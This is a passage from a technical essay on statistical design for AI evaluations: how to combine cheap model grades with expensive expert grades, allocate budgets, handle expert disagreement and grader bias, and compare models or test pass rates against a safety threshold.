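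The grader's past errors are a safer source of probabilities. An evaluator who has a few hundred expert grades from an earlier study can work out how often the grader was wrong at each score, or train a small model to predict the size of its errors.

### The cost-optimal rule

The methods so far start with a fixed list of answers and a fixed number of expert grades. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, start with a budget and a price for each kind of grade, and work out how often to call the expert. If c is the cost of a model grade divided by the cost of an expert grade, and MSE is the average of (Y − f)², the best single probability for all answers is

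π = √(c × MSE / (Var(Y) − MSE))

The grader in the running example has an MSE of 0.16, and the expert grades have a variance of 0.24. If an expert grade costs 1,000 times as much as a model grade, π is √(0.001 × 0.16/0.08), or 4.5%. The evaluator should therefore have experts grade about one answer in 22 and keep adding answers until the budget is spent. If the MSE is close to the variance or above it, the grader is useless in this formula and experts should grade every answer. Recalibrating the grader first makes this less likely, because a recalibrated grader's MSE cannot exceed the variance of the expert grades.

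The second version of the rule sets a separate probability for each answer:

π = γ × √(expected (Y − f)² for that answer), or 1 if this is larger

The constant γ depends on the prices and the grader's errors. If no answer's probability of being graded by an expert reaches the limit of 1, γ is √(c / (Var(Y) − MSE)). Otherwise, experts always grade the most doubtful answers, and the evaluator finds the threshold for these by trying a range of values.

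In the example with four groups of answers, and with experts again 1,000 times as expensive, the probabilities of sending an answer to an expert are 1.0%, 3.1%, 5.2% and 2.3%, in order from the answers rated 99% to those rated 5%. A margin of 5 points then takes about 3,800 answers, 101 of them graded by experts. Using the best single probability for all four groups takes about 4,400 answers, 136 of them graded by experts.

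Angelopoulos and colleagues identify three conditions that decide whether the rule helps:

- The grader's average error must be small.
- The expert grades must vary enough for the grader to have something to explain. What matters is the grader's error relative to this variance.
- The grader's error must be much larger on some answers than on others, and the evaluator must be able to tell which. Without this, the per-answer rule becomes the single probability.

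The price difference matters too, because the saving shrinks as model grades become more expensive relative to expert grades.

For pass-or-fail grades, the first and third conditions conflict, because a grader that is nearly always right makes few errors that could be concentrated in particular answers. The running example fails the third condition because its grader gives only a verdict and is about equally unreliable whether it passes or fails an answer. An evaluator with such a grader would first have to get a useful probability or score from it.

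The main test estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, using 1,073 comparisons. The cheap grader was Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, and the expensive one was the majority verdict of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Neither involved people. The researchers set the rule's parameters using comparisons between other models. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the per-answer rule needed about 40% of the budget the expensive grader would have needed alone.

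They also built a version with clearer differences in difficulty by keeping only the quarter of comparisons where Gemma was most certain and the quarter where it was least certain. The per-answer rule then needed about 50% of the budget, but its advantage over the single probability was larger. On the full set of comparisons, that advantage was fairly small, so most of the saving came from the cheap grades rather than from choosing which answers to check.

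A test with human verdicts used a dataset of answers that had to be correct and supported by a cited document. The improvement was consistent but smaller, and the per-answer rule again did little better than the single probability. The researchers had no related data for setting the parameters, so they used human verdicts on the first 200 examples. For a pass rate near 50%, 200 verdicts alone give a margin of error of about 7 points. An evaluator with a budget of 100 expert grades would use them all before the rule could be applied.

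When Angelopoulos and colleagues gave the rule each answer's true error, which no evaluator could know, it often did much better. Better estimates of where the grader is wrong would therefore help more than refining the formula. Their experiments also assumed an unlimited supply of answers, which they simulated by reusing items. They left the case of a fixed list to later research.

### Tests on language models

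Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of active testing on language models in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. Retraining a surrogate after each grade would take too much computation with large models, so they put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and left it unchanged after that. They tested the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and Gemma-3 4B, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews and of financial news, separating subjective from objective sentences, and detecting hate speech.

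LURE reduced the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, across tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels. Reductions were typically 25% to 50%, and a few were as large as 80%. Squared error under random sampling is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match a 32% reduction.

The 7-billion-parameter model worked well as a surrogate for one ten times its size, and Gemma worked well as a surrogate for Llama. Surrogate estimation did worse than LURE in most cases, the reverse of the earlier result on images. Its estimate depends entirely on the surrogate's predictions, and this surrogate was crude and did not learn from new labels.

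The gains were weaker on MMLU, a harder multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Active testing still beat random sampling in most cases but lost its advantage in the hardest one, the 70-billion-parameter model with examples in its prompt. This matters for expert-graded work because those tasks are usually also difficult for the surrogate.

**Wrong labels.** The method failed clearly in one case, when the large Llama model served as the surrogate for testing itself on film reviews. The researchers checked the items with the highest loss and found that the reference label was wrong for 75% of the 45 items with a loss above 5, and for 67% of the 136 items with a loss above 3. The problem disappeared after they removed all 136 from a list of 10,000.

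If the tested model classifies a review correctly but the reference label is wrong, the recorded loss is large. A good surrogate also classifies the review correctly, so it predicts a small loss and gives the item a low sampling probability. If the item is drawn anyway, its large loss gets a large weight, and one wrong label can distort the whole estimate. The smaller surrogate did not have this problem, probably because it was less certain about these items.

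Expert grades contain mistakes too, and active statistical inference magnifies them in the same way. In the example above, a mistaken fail on an answer rated 99% would lower the estimated pass rate by 2.5 points, compared with 1 point under random sampling with 100 expert grades. A second expert should therefore grade all the answers that had a low sampling probability. Checking just the surprising verdicts would correct only the mistakes that disagree with the grader.

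Evaluators also need to know how precise a single study is. Berrada and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate the error of a LURE result. For most runs with at least 100 labels, the bootstrap's range contained the true error about 94% of the time. With fewer labels, the bootstrap was often very inaccurate, so an evaluator with 50 expert grades could not easily tell whether active testing was helping.

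This study used Llama 2, a model from 2023, on text classification tasks with short lists of possible labels. The results show that the method can work with language models, but they are weak evidence about expert work such as proofs, treatment plans or research code, where there is no list of labels and the grade is usually pass or fail.

The closest test from 2026 is Ma and Candès's *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*. Their method learns the relation between the grader's uncertainty and the sampling probability, instead of assuming that the two are proportional. They used chest X-rays to compare how common an enlarged heart is among patients above and below 40, and sampled labels for 10% to 20% of the images. The effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels, and higher than with PPI or proportional sampling. Careful sampling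 can help more with a ratio between two age groups, one of them much smaller, than with a single pass rate.

Nobody seems to have published a similar test on AI-written answers graded by specialists. A researcher could run one without any new expert time by using the physicians' decisions in *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese medical benchmark. They would hide most of the decisions, let each method choose which to reveal, and compare the resulting estimates with the known average.

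## Dividing a budget between answers, experts and model grades

Evaluators usually fix the number of expert grades before choosing which answers experts will grade. An evaluator who starts with a budget instead can spend it on model grades for more answers, expert grades for more answers, or grades from additional experts on the same answers. The best split depends on the prices and on why expert grades vary.

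### Model grades per expert grade

Let c be the price of a model grade as a fraction of the price of an expert grade. If the model grader grades T answers and experts grade n of them, the total cost, counted in expert grades, is n + cT. Rearranging the variance of the tuned PPI estimate gives

Var(Y) × ((1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/T)

Only expert grades reduce the first term, and model grades reduce the second. With r for the number of answers per expert grade, T/n, the cost of reaching a given precision is proportional to

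(1 + cr) × (1 − ρ² + ρ²/r)

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on r. The cost of extra model grades, c(1 − ρ²)r, rises with r, and the remaining noise, ρ²/r, falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, so the best ratio is

r = √(ρ² / (c(1 − ρ²)))

If an expert grade costs $60 and a model grade costs 12 cents, c is 1/500. The grader in the running example has a ρ² of 0.44, which makes r 19.8, so the evaluator should collect about 20 answers for each one that an expert grades. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a single sampling probability for a fixed budget, which is the same rule if the evaluator recalibrates the model grades first. Raw grades have a larger error, so an evaluator who uses them under that rule sends about one answer in 16 to an expert.

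The table shows what a margin of 5 points costs at a 60% pass rate, with the total counted in expert grades.

| Answers per expert grade | Expert grades | Answers in all | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 369 | 369 | 369 |
| 2 | 288 | 575 | 289 |
| 5 | 239 | 1,195 | 241 |
| 10 | 223 | 2,228 | 227 |
| 20 | 215 | 4,293 | 223 |
| 50 | 210 | 10,489 | 231 |
| 100 | 208 | 20,815 | 250 |
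| 500 | 207 | 103,426 | 414 |

Plans with 10 to 50 answers per expert grade cost nearly the same, so the 10 used in the running example costs only about 2% more than the optimum. At 500, the evaluation costs more than using experts alone. An imprecise estimate of ρ² adds little to the cost. If the true value were 0.26 or 0.66, the ends of the range estimated earlier from the 100 expert grades, a plan with 20 answers per expert grade would cost only about 1% more than the best plan.

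The model grader pays for itself if ρ² is above 4c/(1 + c)², or roughly 4c. That threshold is under 1% when an expert grade costs 500 times as much as a model grade, and about 8% when it costs 50 times as much. Arawjo advises aiming for a much higher ρ² of at least 0.4, at which the effective sample size grows by about half. The break-even threshold leaves out the work of building and checking the grader, which would not be worth doing for a saving of 1% or 2%.

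Model grades save less money when answers are expensive to produce, as they can be when an AI agent works on a task for hours. If each answer costs a quarter as much as an expert grade and model grades are nearly free, the best design has only 1.8 answers per expert grade. Using the model grader then cuts the total cost by about 7%, compared with 39% when answers are free.

Some evaluators cannot choose the size of the pool. Chen and colleagues take it as given in their power analysis, because a biomedical study often has a fixed number of patients or cells and only the labelling can vary. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) consider social science studies, where language models can stand in for some of the people. They choose the numbers of human and model responses together under a cost constraint.

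*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) lists combinations of human ratings and model grades that reach the same precision, so the evaluator can choose among them. With a ρ² of 0.7, matching the precision of 200 human ratings alone takes 65 human ratings if the model grades 2,000 answers, or 93 if it grades 400. The extra 1,600 model grades replace 28 human ratings, which saves money if a human rating costs more than about 57 times as much as a model grade.

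Kim also divides the human ratings unevenly between different kinds of question. In one example, ρ² is 0.8 on 500 answers and 0.3 on another 500. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings then takes 94 ratings, 33 on the first kind and 61 on the second, compared with about 101 if both kinds are rated at the same rate. The largest saving over equal rates in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%, with ρ² at 0.8 and 0.1. With ρ² at 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%.

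### How many experts should grade each answer

Because experts disagree, Chaganty and colleagues split the variance of a human grade into two parts. Call them σ_between², which measures how much answers differ in the share of experts who would pass them, and σ_within², which measures how much experts differ over the same answer. If k experts grade each of n answers, the variance of the average is

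(σ_between² + σ_within²/k)/n

Grading more answers reduces both parts of the variance, while adding experts per answer reduces only the part caused by expert disagreement. With n answers, k experts per answer and a fixed number of grades B = n × k, the variance is (k × σ_between² + σ_within²)/B, which increases with k. If only grading time is limited, one expert per answer is therefore best, however much the experts disagree.

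Suppose the two parts are equal, as Chaganty and colleagues found for ratings of the overall quality of summaries, and an evaluator can afford 300 expert grades. At a 60% pass rate, each part is 0.12. The last column adds the running example's grader and an unlimited pool.

| Design | Margin, experts alone | Margin with the model grader |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers, 1 expert each | 5.5 points | 4.1 points |
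| 150 answers, 2 experts each | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 100 answers, 3 experts each | 7.8 points | 4.6 points |
| 60 answers, 5 experts each | 9.6 points | 5.0 points |

Repeated grading loses much less precision when there is a good model grader. The model grader accounts for 0.106 of the 0.12 variance between answers but none of the disagreement among experts, so most of the remaining variance is expert disagreement, which a second expert grade reduces.

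This matters when an answer has a fixed cost before any expert can grade it, such as getting research code to run. If that cost is a and each grade costs e, the best number of experts is

k = √((σ_within²/σ_between²) × (a/e))

rounded to a whole number and never below one. In the example without a model grader, two experts per answer beat one only if the fixed cost is more than twice the cost of a grade. With the grader, σ_between² is only the part that the grader leaves unexplained, and two experts are better as soon as the fixed cost exceeds about a quarter of the cost of a grade.

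Evidence from real ratings supports the simple rule of rating more items once each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings per document on half as many documents. A theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt, cited in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), also favours new items over repeated labels when the budget is large enough, but only under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons.

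**Estimating a panel's pass rate.** Grading each answer with one expert estimates how often a single expert would pass an answer, which can differ from how often a panel would. Suppose a single expert passes 70% of answers. If every expert passes the same 70%, a majority of three also passes 70%. But if 70% of experts would pass each answer, a majority of three passes 78%, and only 34% pass unanimously. Single grades look the same in both cases, so an evaluator who wants to report a panel's pass rate has to convene panels, as the First Proof organisers did.

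Measuring disagreement between experts also takes several grades per answer, but only for a random subset. A small subset gives only a rough estimate. If two experts agree on about 70% of answers, having both grade 30 answers gives their agreement rate to within 16 points, and 100 answers gives it to within 9.

### How much experts disagree

The largest recent data on expert disagreement come from physicians' judgments of rubric items in HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Most cases had only two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

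The physicians passed 77% of cases, so two who passed cases at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. The observed agreement of about 78% implies a correlation of roughly 0.38 between two physicians' grades. A model grader could therefore save at most about 38% of these grades. This limit is close to those for reviewers of research papers and the *GDPval* professionals.

Agreement can be even lower in scientific grading. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight people judged whether published papers matched a model's predictions of future research. On the 30 pairs that at least two of them labelled, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.135, which would limit the saving to about 14%. This is weak evidence about independent experts because the sample was small, the raters were the authors and members of their research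 group, and they had only brief instructions.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for causes of disagreement between physicians that an evaluator could fix. The physicians' specialty had no detectable effect, and neither surface features of the text nor its meaning, as captured by a language model, predicted disagreement well. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Supplying the missing facts should reduce disagreement, but such gaps explained only about 3% of the variance.

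**Lenient and strict experts.** Steady differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in grades. Even this small share matters because each expert's leniency affects every answer they grade, so their grades are correlated, like those in the clusters of related questions described earlier. If five physicians each graded 20 of the running example's 100 answers, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.024, or 1.46, and the 100 grades would give as much information as 69 independent ones. If one physician graded all 100, they would give as much as 30.

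A model grader does not remove this noise, because the correction uses the experts' grades as the reference. With five physicians, the margin for tuned PPI would be about 9.9 points instead of 7.5. Assigning the answers at random to 20 physicians, five each, would reduce it to 8.1. An evaluator with a fixed number of expert hours should therefore spread them over many experts.

Averaging several experts' grades removes some of their noise, so a model grader correlates better with the average than with any one expert. In the example where expert noise makes up half the variance of a single grade, the same model grader has a ρ² of 0.44 against one expert, 0.66 against the average of three and 0.88 against the average of a very large panel. An evaluator who plans a study with one expert per answer but uses the ρ² of 0.66 reported for a panel of three will collect too few grades. With an unlimited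 pool of model-graded answers, a margin of error of 5 points takes 207 single grades, not the 125 that a ρ² of 0.66 implies.

### Errors that all the experts share

The formulas treat disagreement between experts as noise that averages out, so they don't account for mistakes that every expert would make. Suppose 5% of a model's proofs contain a flaw so subtle that all qualified referees miss it. The estimated pass rate will then be 5 points too high on average, whether there are 100 expert grades or 10,000, and whether each proof has one referee or five. More grades narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value, and the high agreement makes the grades look trustworthy.

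A better model grader would not help, because PPI counts every disagreement with the experts as the grader's error. In the running example, the grader failed six answers that the experts passed. If three of those had a real flaw, the grader was right to fail them, but the correction would still add them back to the pass rate. Methods that infer the true verdict from the pattern of agreement among raters, such as Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, do not solve this either. They assume that raters make mistakes independently, so they treat a mistake shared by every rater as the true verdict.

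Only evidence from outside the panel, such as a formal proof check, a repeat of the experiment or the patient's eventual outcome, can reveal errors that the experts share. An evaluator can seldom collect such evidence for many answers, but a few dozen checks would show whether shared errors are common. Without them, a report should describe the result as the fraction of answers that experts would pass, not the fraction that are correct.

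### Questions with no single right verdict

Experts sometimes disagree about an answer because qualified people can reasonably differ on the question, such as how much risk to accept in a treatment. If the evaluator wants the average share of experts who would pass an answer, one expert per answer still gives an unbiased and precise estimate. The evaluator needs a different design to measure how opinion divides on each answer, or how closely a model reproduces that division.

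Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied the second kind of goal. They fitted statistical models to existing datasets of human ratings, many of them about offensive or toxic text, and simulated a test of whether one AI system matches the raters better than another. For many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item were too few. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than rating more items with fewer ratings each.

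This is consistent with the rule of one expert per answer, because Homan and colleagues mainly measured the distance between a system's ratings and the average human rating on each item. A noisy average adds to that distance whether it is too high or too low, so the noise does not cancel across items as it does in a pass rate. They also had to extrapolate in their simulations, since the datasets they describe in detail had only five ratings per item.

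The best number of raters depends on the measure and the data. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) resampled real ratings instead of simulating them. It compared a system whose ratings matched the human pool with one whose ratings were 30% random, and looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to tell the two apart.

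On a dataset of offensive text rated by people in 21 countries, 1,000 ratings were enough for a measure that compares the whole spread of opinion, with 100 people rating each of 10 items. For a measure based on the most common verdict, at least 10,000 were needed. On a set of toxic comments, 500 ratings, one per comment, were enough for the same verdict-based measure. That number rose to 2,500 when the resampling accounted for people rating comments in batches of 20. An analysis that ignores who gave each grade can therefore substantially overstate its precision.

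The raters in these datasets were not specialists, and no comparable dataset seems to exist in which many experts grade each AI-written proof or treatment plan. Collecting 100 expert verdicts per answer would be too expensive. A realistic compromise is to collect one expert grade for most answers and three to five for a small random subset, which gives a precise average and some idea of how experts' opinions differ.

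### Several model graders at once

Evaluators can often choose between a small, cheap model grader and a larger, more accurate one, or use both. Suppose the running example's grader still costs 1/500 of an expert grade, and a better one costs 1/50 and has a ρ² of 0.6. Suppose also that the cheap grader adds nothing for an answer that the better one has graded. The evaluator can then arrange the graders in a cascade:

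1. The cheap grader grades a large set of answers.
2. The better grader grades a random part of that set, and its grades correct the cheap grader's average.
3. Experts grade a random part of that part, and their grades correct the better grader's average.

The variance now has one term for each of the three stages, and the same reasoning as before gives the best sizes. The table shows the sizes that reach a margin of 5 points with the smallest total budget, again counted in expert grades.

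| Graders used | Expert grades | Better grader's answers | Cheap grader's answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 369 | none | none | 369 |
| Cheap grader | 215 | none | 4,256 | 223 |
| Better grader | 173 | 1,499 | none | 203 |
| Both, in a cascade | 168 | 750 | 3,931 | 190 |

Most of the saving comes from having any decent grader, and the cascade costs 6% less than using the better grader alone.

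*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to any number of graders and any combination of them. Each combination has its own price, so the method can account for graders that share work. The method uses a set of fully graded answers to estimate how the graders vary with the reference grades and with each other. It then optimises how many answers each combination should grade and how much weight each grade gets. If the analyst knows these relationships exactly, no other estimator within the budget has a lower worst-case error. A poor estimate of them makes the result less precise, but does not bias it if the estimate comes from separate data.

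With 250 reference grades and a varying budget for model grades, the method had a lower error at every budget than every alternative tested. The alternatives were the reference grades alone, tuned PPI with one grader, and tuned PPI with all the graders on every answer. Among these, tuned PPI with a cheap grader did best on small budgets, because the evaluator could afford many more grades, and tuned PPI with all the graders did best on large ones. The method moved between these two approaches as the budget changed.

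In a test on Chatbot Arena votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro without its reasoning mode was never the best single grader. It cost more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its grades correlated no better with the human votes.

In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether mathematical solutions contained an error, and the researchers recorded its verdict after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning, up to about 500 words, made the verdicts more accurate but not reliably less biased. More computing therefore raised ρ², but reference grades were still needed.

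In the third test, several copies of a small model debated each other to check facts in AI-written biographies. Adding copies improved accuracy more than adding rounds of debate. The reference was the majority of five verdicts from a stronger model, not human grades, so the test shows that the allocation works but not how well it would work with experts.

At the largest budgets in that test, the 95% intervals had about 94% coverage. The method uses the same 250 grades to estimate the relations between graders and to correct their averages, which causes a small bias that becomes visible once model grades are plentiful. The bias disappeared with 1,000 reference grades. An evaluator with 100 expert grades and five candidate graders would be estimating 15 correlations from those 100 answers, so settling on one or two graders is safer.

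## Comparing models and testing against a threshold

Evaluators usually estimate pass rates to make a decision. A hospital choosing between two AI models wants to know which one writes better treatment plans, and a developer wants to know whether a new model is better than the old one. A safety team may want to know whether a model succeeds at dangerous tasks often enough to need extra safeguards. The first two decisions depend on the difference between two pass rates, and the third depends on whether one pass rate is above a threshold. When the difference or the distance from the threshold is small, evaluators need far more than the 100 expert grades in the running example.

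### Two models on the same questions

Suppose experts would pass 60% of model A's answers and 55% of model B's. A study comparing the two models has a *statistically significant* result if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The study's *power* is the chance of getting such a result when the difference is real, and evaluators commonly aim for 80%.

The 95% interval excludes zero if the estimated difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. 80% of estimates are higher than the point 0.84 standard errors below the true difference, so 80% power requires a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

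If each model answers its own random set of n questions, the variance of the difference is (0.24 + 0.2475)/n, the sum of the two models' variances. Making 5 points equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

n = 7.85 × 0.4875/0.05²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. That is about 1,531 answers per model, or 3,062 expert grades.

Now suppose both models answer the same questions and the experts' verdicts on them differ for 25% of questions. Only A passes on 15% and only B passes on 10%. For each question, let D be A's grade minus B's, which is 1, −1 or 0. Its mean is 0.05 and its variance is 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475, so

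n = 7.85 × 0.2475/0.05²

This gives about 777 questions, or 1,554 expert grades. At 36 minutes per grade, the paired design saves about 900 expert hours.

Pairing helps because a hard question lowers both models' scores, and that shared effect disappears when the evaluator subtracts one grade from the other. In the example, the correlation between the two models' grades is 0.49. Miller recommends pairing wherever possible because scores are likely to be correlated even between unrelated models. It cannot remove the randomness in each model's own answers, since chance variation in A's answer is unrelated to chance variation in B's. If a report gives only the two standard errors and the correlation, a reader can still calculate the paired standard error:

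√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

Checking whether two separate intervals overlap ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. With 777 questions, A's interval would run from 56.6% to 63.4% and B's from 51.5% to 58.5%. These overlap, but the paired interval for the difference runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points, which excludes zero.

The standard test for comparing two models on pass-or-fail grades is McNemar's. As *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains, it uses only the questions on which the models' results differ. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, 15 are passed only by model A and 10 only by model B. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 42% of the time, so the result is little evidence that A is better. This percentage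 is the *p-value*, and values below 5% usually count as significant. With 100 questions, the true difference would have to be about 13.5 percentage points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% *power*).

Standard software can give the wrong number of questions for a paired design. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares five ways of calculating this number for pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, where the correct number is 1,028. Three of the methods, including G\*Power and R's pwr, give 736 answers per group for an unpaired study. Multiplying by 1 − 0.3 to allow for the pairing then gives 515, about half the number needed, because 736 reflects the variance of only one group.

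### Adding a model grader

Prediction-powered inference works on differences just as it does on single grades. Let G be the model grader's grade for A's answer minus its grade for B's. The evaluator averages G over the questions without expert grades and corrects that average with the errors, G − D, on the questions that experts graded. In their power analysis, Chen and colleagues give the variance of the tuned estimate as

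(Var(D)/n) × (1 − Corr(D, G)² × N/(n + N))

This is the earlier formula with differences in place of grades, so the saving depends on how well the *differences* in the model grades track the differences in the expert grades.

That correlation can be much lower than the correlation for one model's answers. Suppose the grader has the running example's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.75 on both models, and its mistakes on one model's answers are unrelated to its mistakes on the other's. Then ρ² is 0.44 for each model separately but only 0.28 for the difference. The table shows how many expert grades each design needs for 80% power if the pool of model-graded answers is unlimited.

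| Design | Questions per model | Expert grades | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, experts alone | 1,531 | 3,062 | 1,837 |
| Different questions, with the grader | 858 | 1,716 | 1,030 |
| Same questions, experts alone | 777 | 1,554 | 932 |
| Same questions, with the grader | 556 | 1,112 | 667 |

The grader reduces the number of expert grades needed by 44% when the models answer different questions and by 28% when they answer the same ones. The reduction is smaller with the same questions because much of what a grader can predict is whether a question is hard, and comparing the models on the same questions already removes the effect of difficulty.

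A grader that passed every answer to an easy question and failed every answer to a hard one would correlate well with the experts on each model, but G would always be zero, so the grader would not reduce the number of expert grades needed for a comparison. A grader can also be more useful for comparing two models than for scoring one. If it scores all essays on one topic ten points too high, the error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's. Translation metrics are closer to the first case, since the correlations reported earlier were lower for differences between systems than for single systems. An evaluator who plans a comparison therefore needs experts to grade both models' answers to the same questions, both in a pilot and in the main study.

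### When the grader favours one model

A constant bias cancels in a comparison if it is the same for both models, but a grader that is more lenient towards one of them skews the result. Many model graders favor longer or more confident answers, and some favor answers from their own model family.

Suppose experts would pass 60% of the answers from each of two models, but the second writes longer answers. The grader passes 64% of the first model's answers and 72% of the second's. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of this 8-point gap is at most 2.1 points, so the gap looks highly significant even though the models are equally good. The same bias toward longer answers would hide a real 8-point advantage for the first model.

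PPI removes the false gap because the mean of G − D on the expert-graded questions is 8 points. Experts have to grade answers from both models for this to work. If they grade only the first model's answers, they measure a bias of 4 points, and subtracting it from both scores leaves the false gap unchanged.

**Ranking without expert grades.** Some evaluators skip expert grades and hope that the grader still ranks the models correctly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this works. With pass-or-fail grades, it is enough for the grader to be better than chance and to have the same sensitivity and specificity on every model. The pass rate it reports then rises steadily with the true pass rate, so given enough answers, the ranking is correct even if the reported pass rates are wrong. If graders may treat their own answers differently but are consistent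 on all others, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two graders and four models.

When answers can earn three or more different scores, a grader's scores may not reveal which model is better, even if its error rates are the same for every model. Suppose answers earn 0, 1 or 2 points. The grader gives model X one point on 90% of answers and zero on the rest. It gives model Y two points on 25%, one point on 35% and zero on 40%. If the grader is always right, X averages 0.90 points and Y averages 0.85. But if the grader gives only one point to half of the answers that deserve two, and makes no other mistakes, then 50% of Y's answers deserve two points and 10% deserve one. Y then averages 1.10, while X stays at 0.90. The grader's scores alone cannot show which case is true.

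Vossler and colleagues tested how much rankings on five datasets changed under different assumptions about the graders. The rankings held up on some datasets, including one of text summaries, but not on others, such as the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. Their condition for pass-or-fail grades is also strict, and the grader in Fiedler's biology test did not meet it.

### Significance tests that allow for the grader

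Significance tests run directly on model grades produce too many false findings, so Arawjo wrote corrected versions of nine common tests for his software package, evalstats. They compare two or more groups, whether or not the groups share the same questions. Five compare averages, and the other four compare ranks, which suits scores on a scale such as 1 to 5.

The rank-based tests needed a new construction because PPI corrects averages over individual answers, and an answer's rank depends on all the others. For the Mann–Whitney test, for example, Arawjo corrects an estimate of the probability that a random answer from one group scores higher than a random answer from the other.

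In simulated studies where the groups were equally good, all nine corrected tests had false positive rates close to the intended 5% when the human-graded answers were a random sample. The simulations covered 2,046 combinations of sample size, type of data, and grader bias and noise for each test.

When the tests were run on uncorrected model grades, better agreement with people did not reliably lower the false-positive rate. On 1-to-5 scales, the rate was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to 5% only when they were above 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate rose with the correlation between model and human scores. On pass-or-fail grades, a higher kappa did lower the rate, but tests using one simulated grader with a kappa of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time.

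This happens because a consistent grader has less noise to mask its favouritism. Suppose two models are equally good and the grader favours one by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. If the differences in its grades have a standard deviation of 1 point, a study with 400 questions will find a significant difference about half the time. If the grader becomes more consistent and the standard deviation falls to 0.7, the study will find one about 80% of the time. Agreement would improve too, unless the favouritism grew.

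Arawjo's demonstration with real model graders used 860 essays by students learning English. Trained raters had scored all of them, and their scores did not differ significantly between the four topics (p = 0.47). The average scores from six model graders did differ significantly (p = 0.0002), because the graders scored one topic too high and another slightly too low. With 30 human-graded essays per topic, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.31. Over 300 random choices of which essays people graded, it found a difference in 5% of cases. This is good evidence that the correction works, though the demonstration compared groups of students, not AI models.

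In another demonstration, a model grader's bias hides an improvement. An imaginary student adds style rules to an AI's instructions so that it writes plainer feedback for people practising job interviews. The student runs the old and new versions on 60 practice sessions and has a model grader score the feedback out of 25. The new version scores 0.08 points lower, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the rules seem to make no difference. The student then grades 15 pieces of feedback from each version by hand. Correcting the model grader's scores with these grades gives an estimate that the new version is 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

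The grader gave longer feedback higher scores, which hid the new version's improvement because its feedback was shorter. The grader's agreement with the student was 0.83, which would normally be reassuring. Arawjo generated these scores and set the length bias to almost cancel a true gain of 1.5 points, so the example cannot show how often such reversals happen. In 60 repetitions, the correction changed the verdict only about 63% of the time, so 15 grades per version were often too few.

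Arawjo's minimum ρ² of 0.4 for using a grader comes from these simulations. At that level, the corrected tests performed as if there were about 1.6 times as many human grades on average, and never less than 1.36 times as many. He considers a grader with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use, because in the worst case measured at that level, the correction was equivalent to having only 1.06 times as many grades. He also recommends at least 30 human grades per group. In a paired comparison, the relevant ρ² is the one for differences.

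The limit of 0.4 may be too strict when expert time is expensive. In the paired comparison above, the grader's ρ² is 0.28, but using the grader still saves 442 expert grades, or about 265 hours. The limit makes more sense for small studies. By Arawjo's calculation, with 30 human grades and 300 model grades per group, even a ρ² of 0.4 is worth only about 17 extra human grades.

### Testing against a limit

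Suppose a developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards if a model can pass 70% or more of a class of dangerous tasks. The evaluator wants to show that the model is below this limit, but might wrongly clear a model that is at or above it, or fail to clear one that is below it. Evaluators usually keep the chance of the first mistake at 5% or less, then collect enough grades to make the second unlikely.

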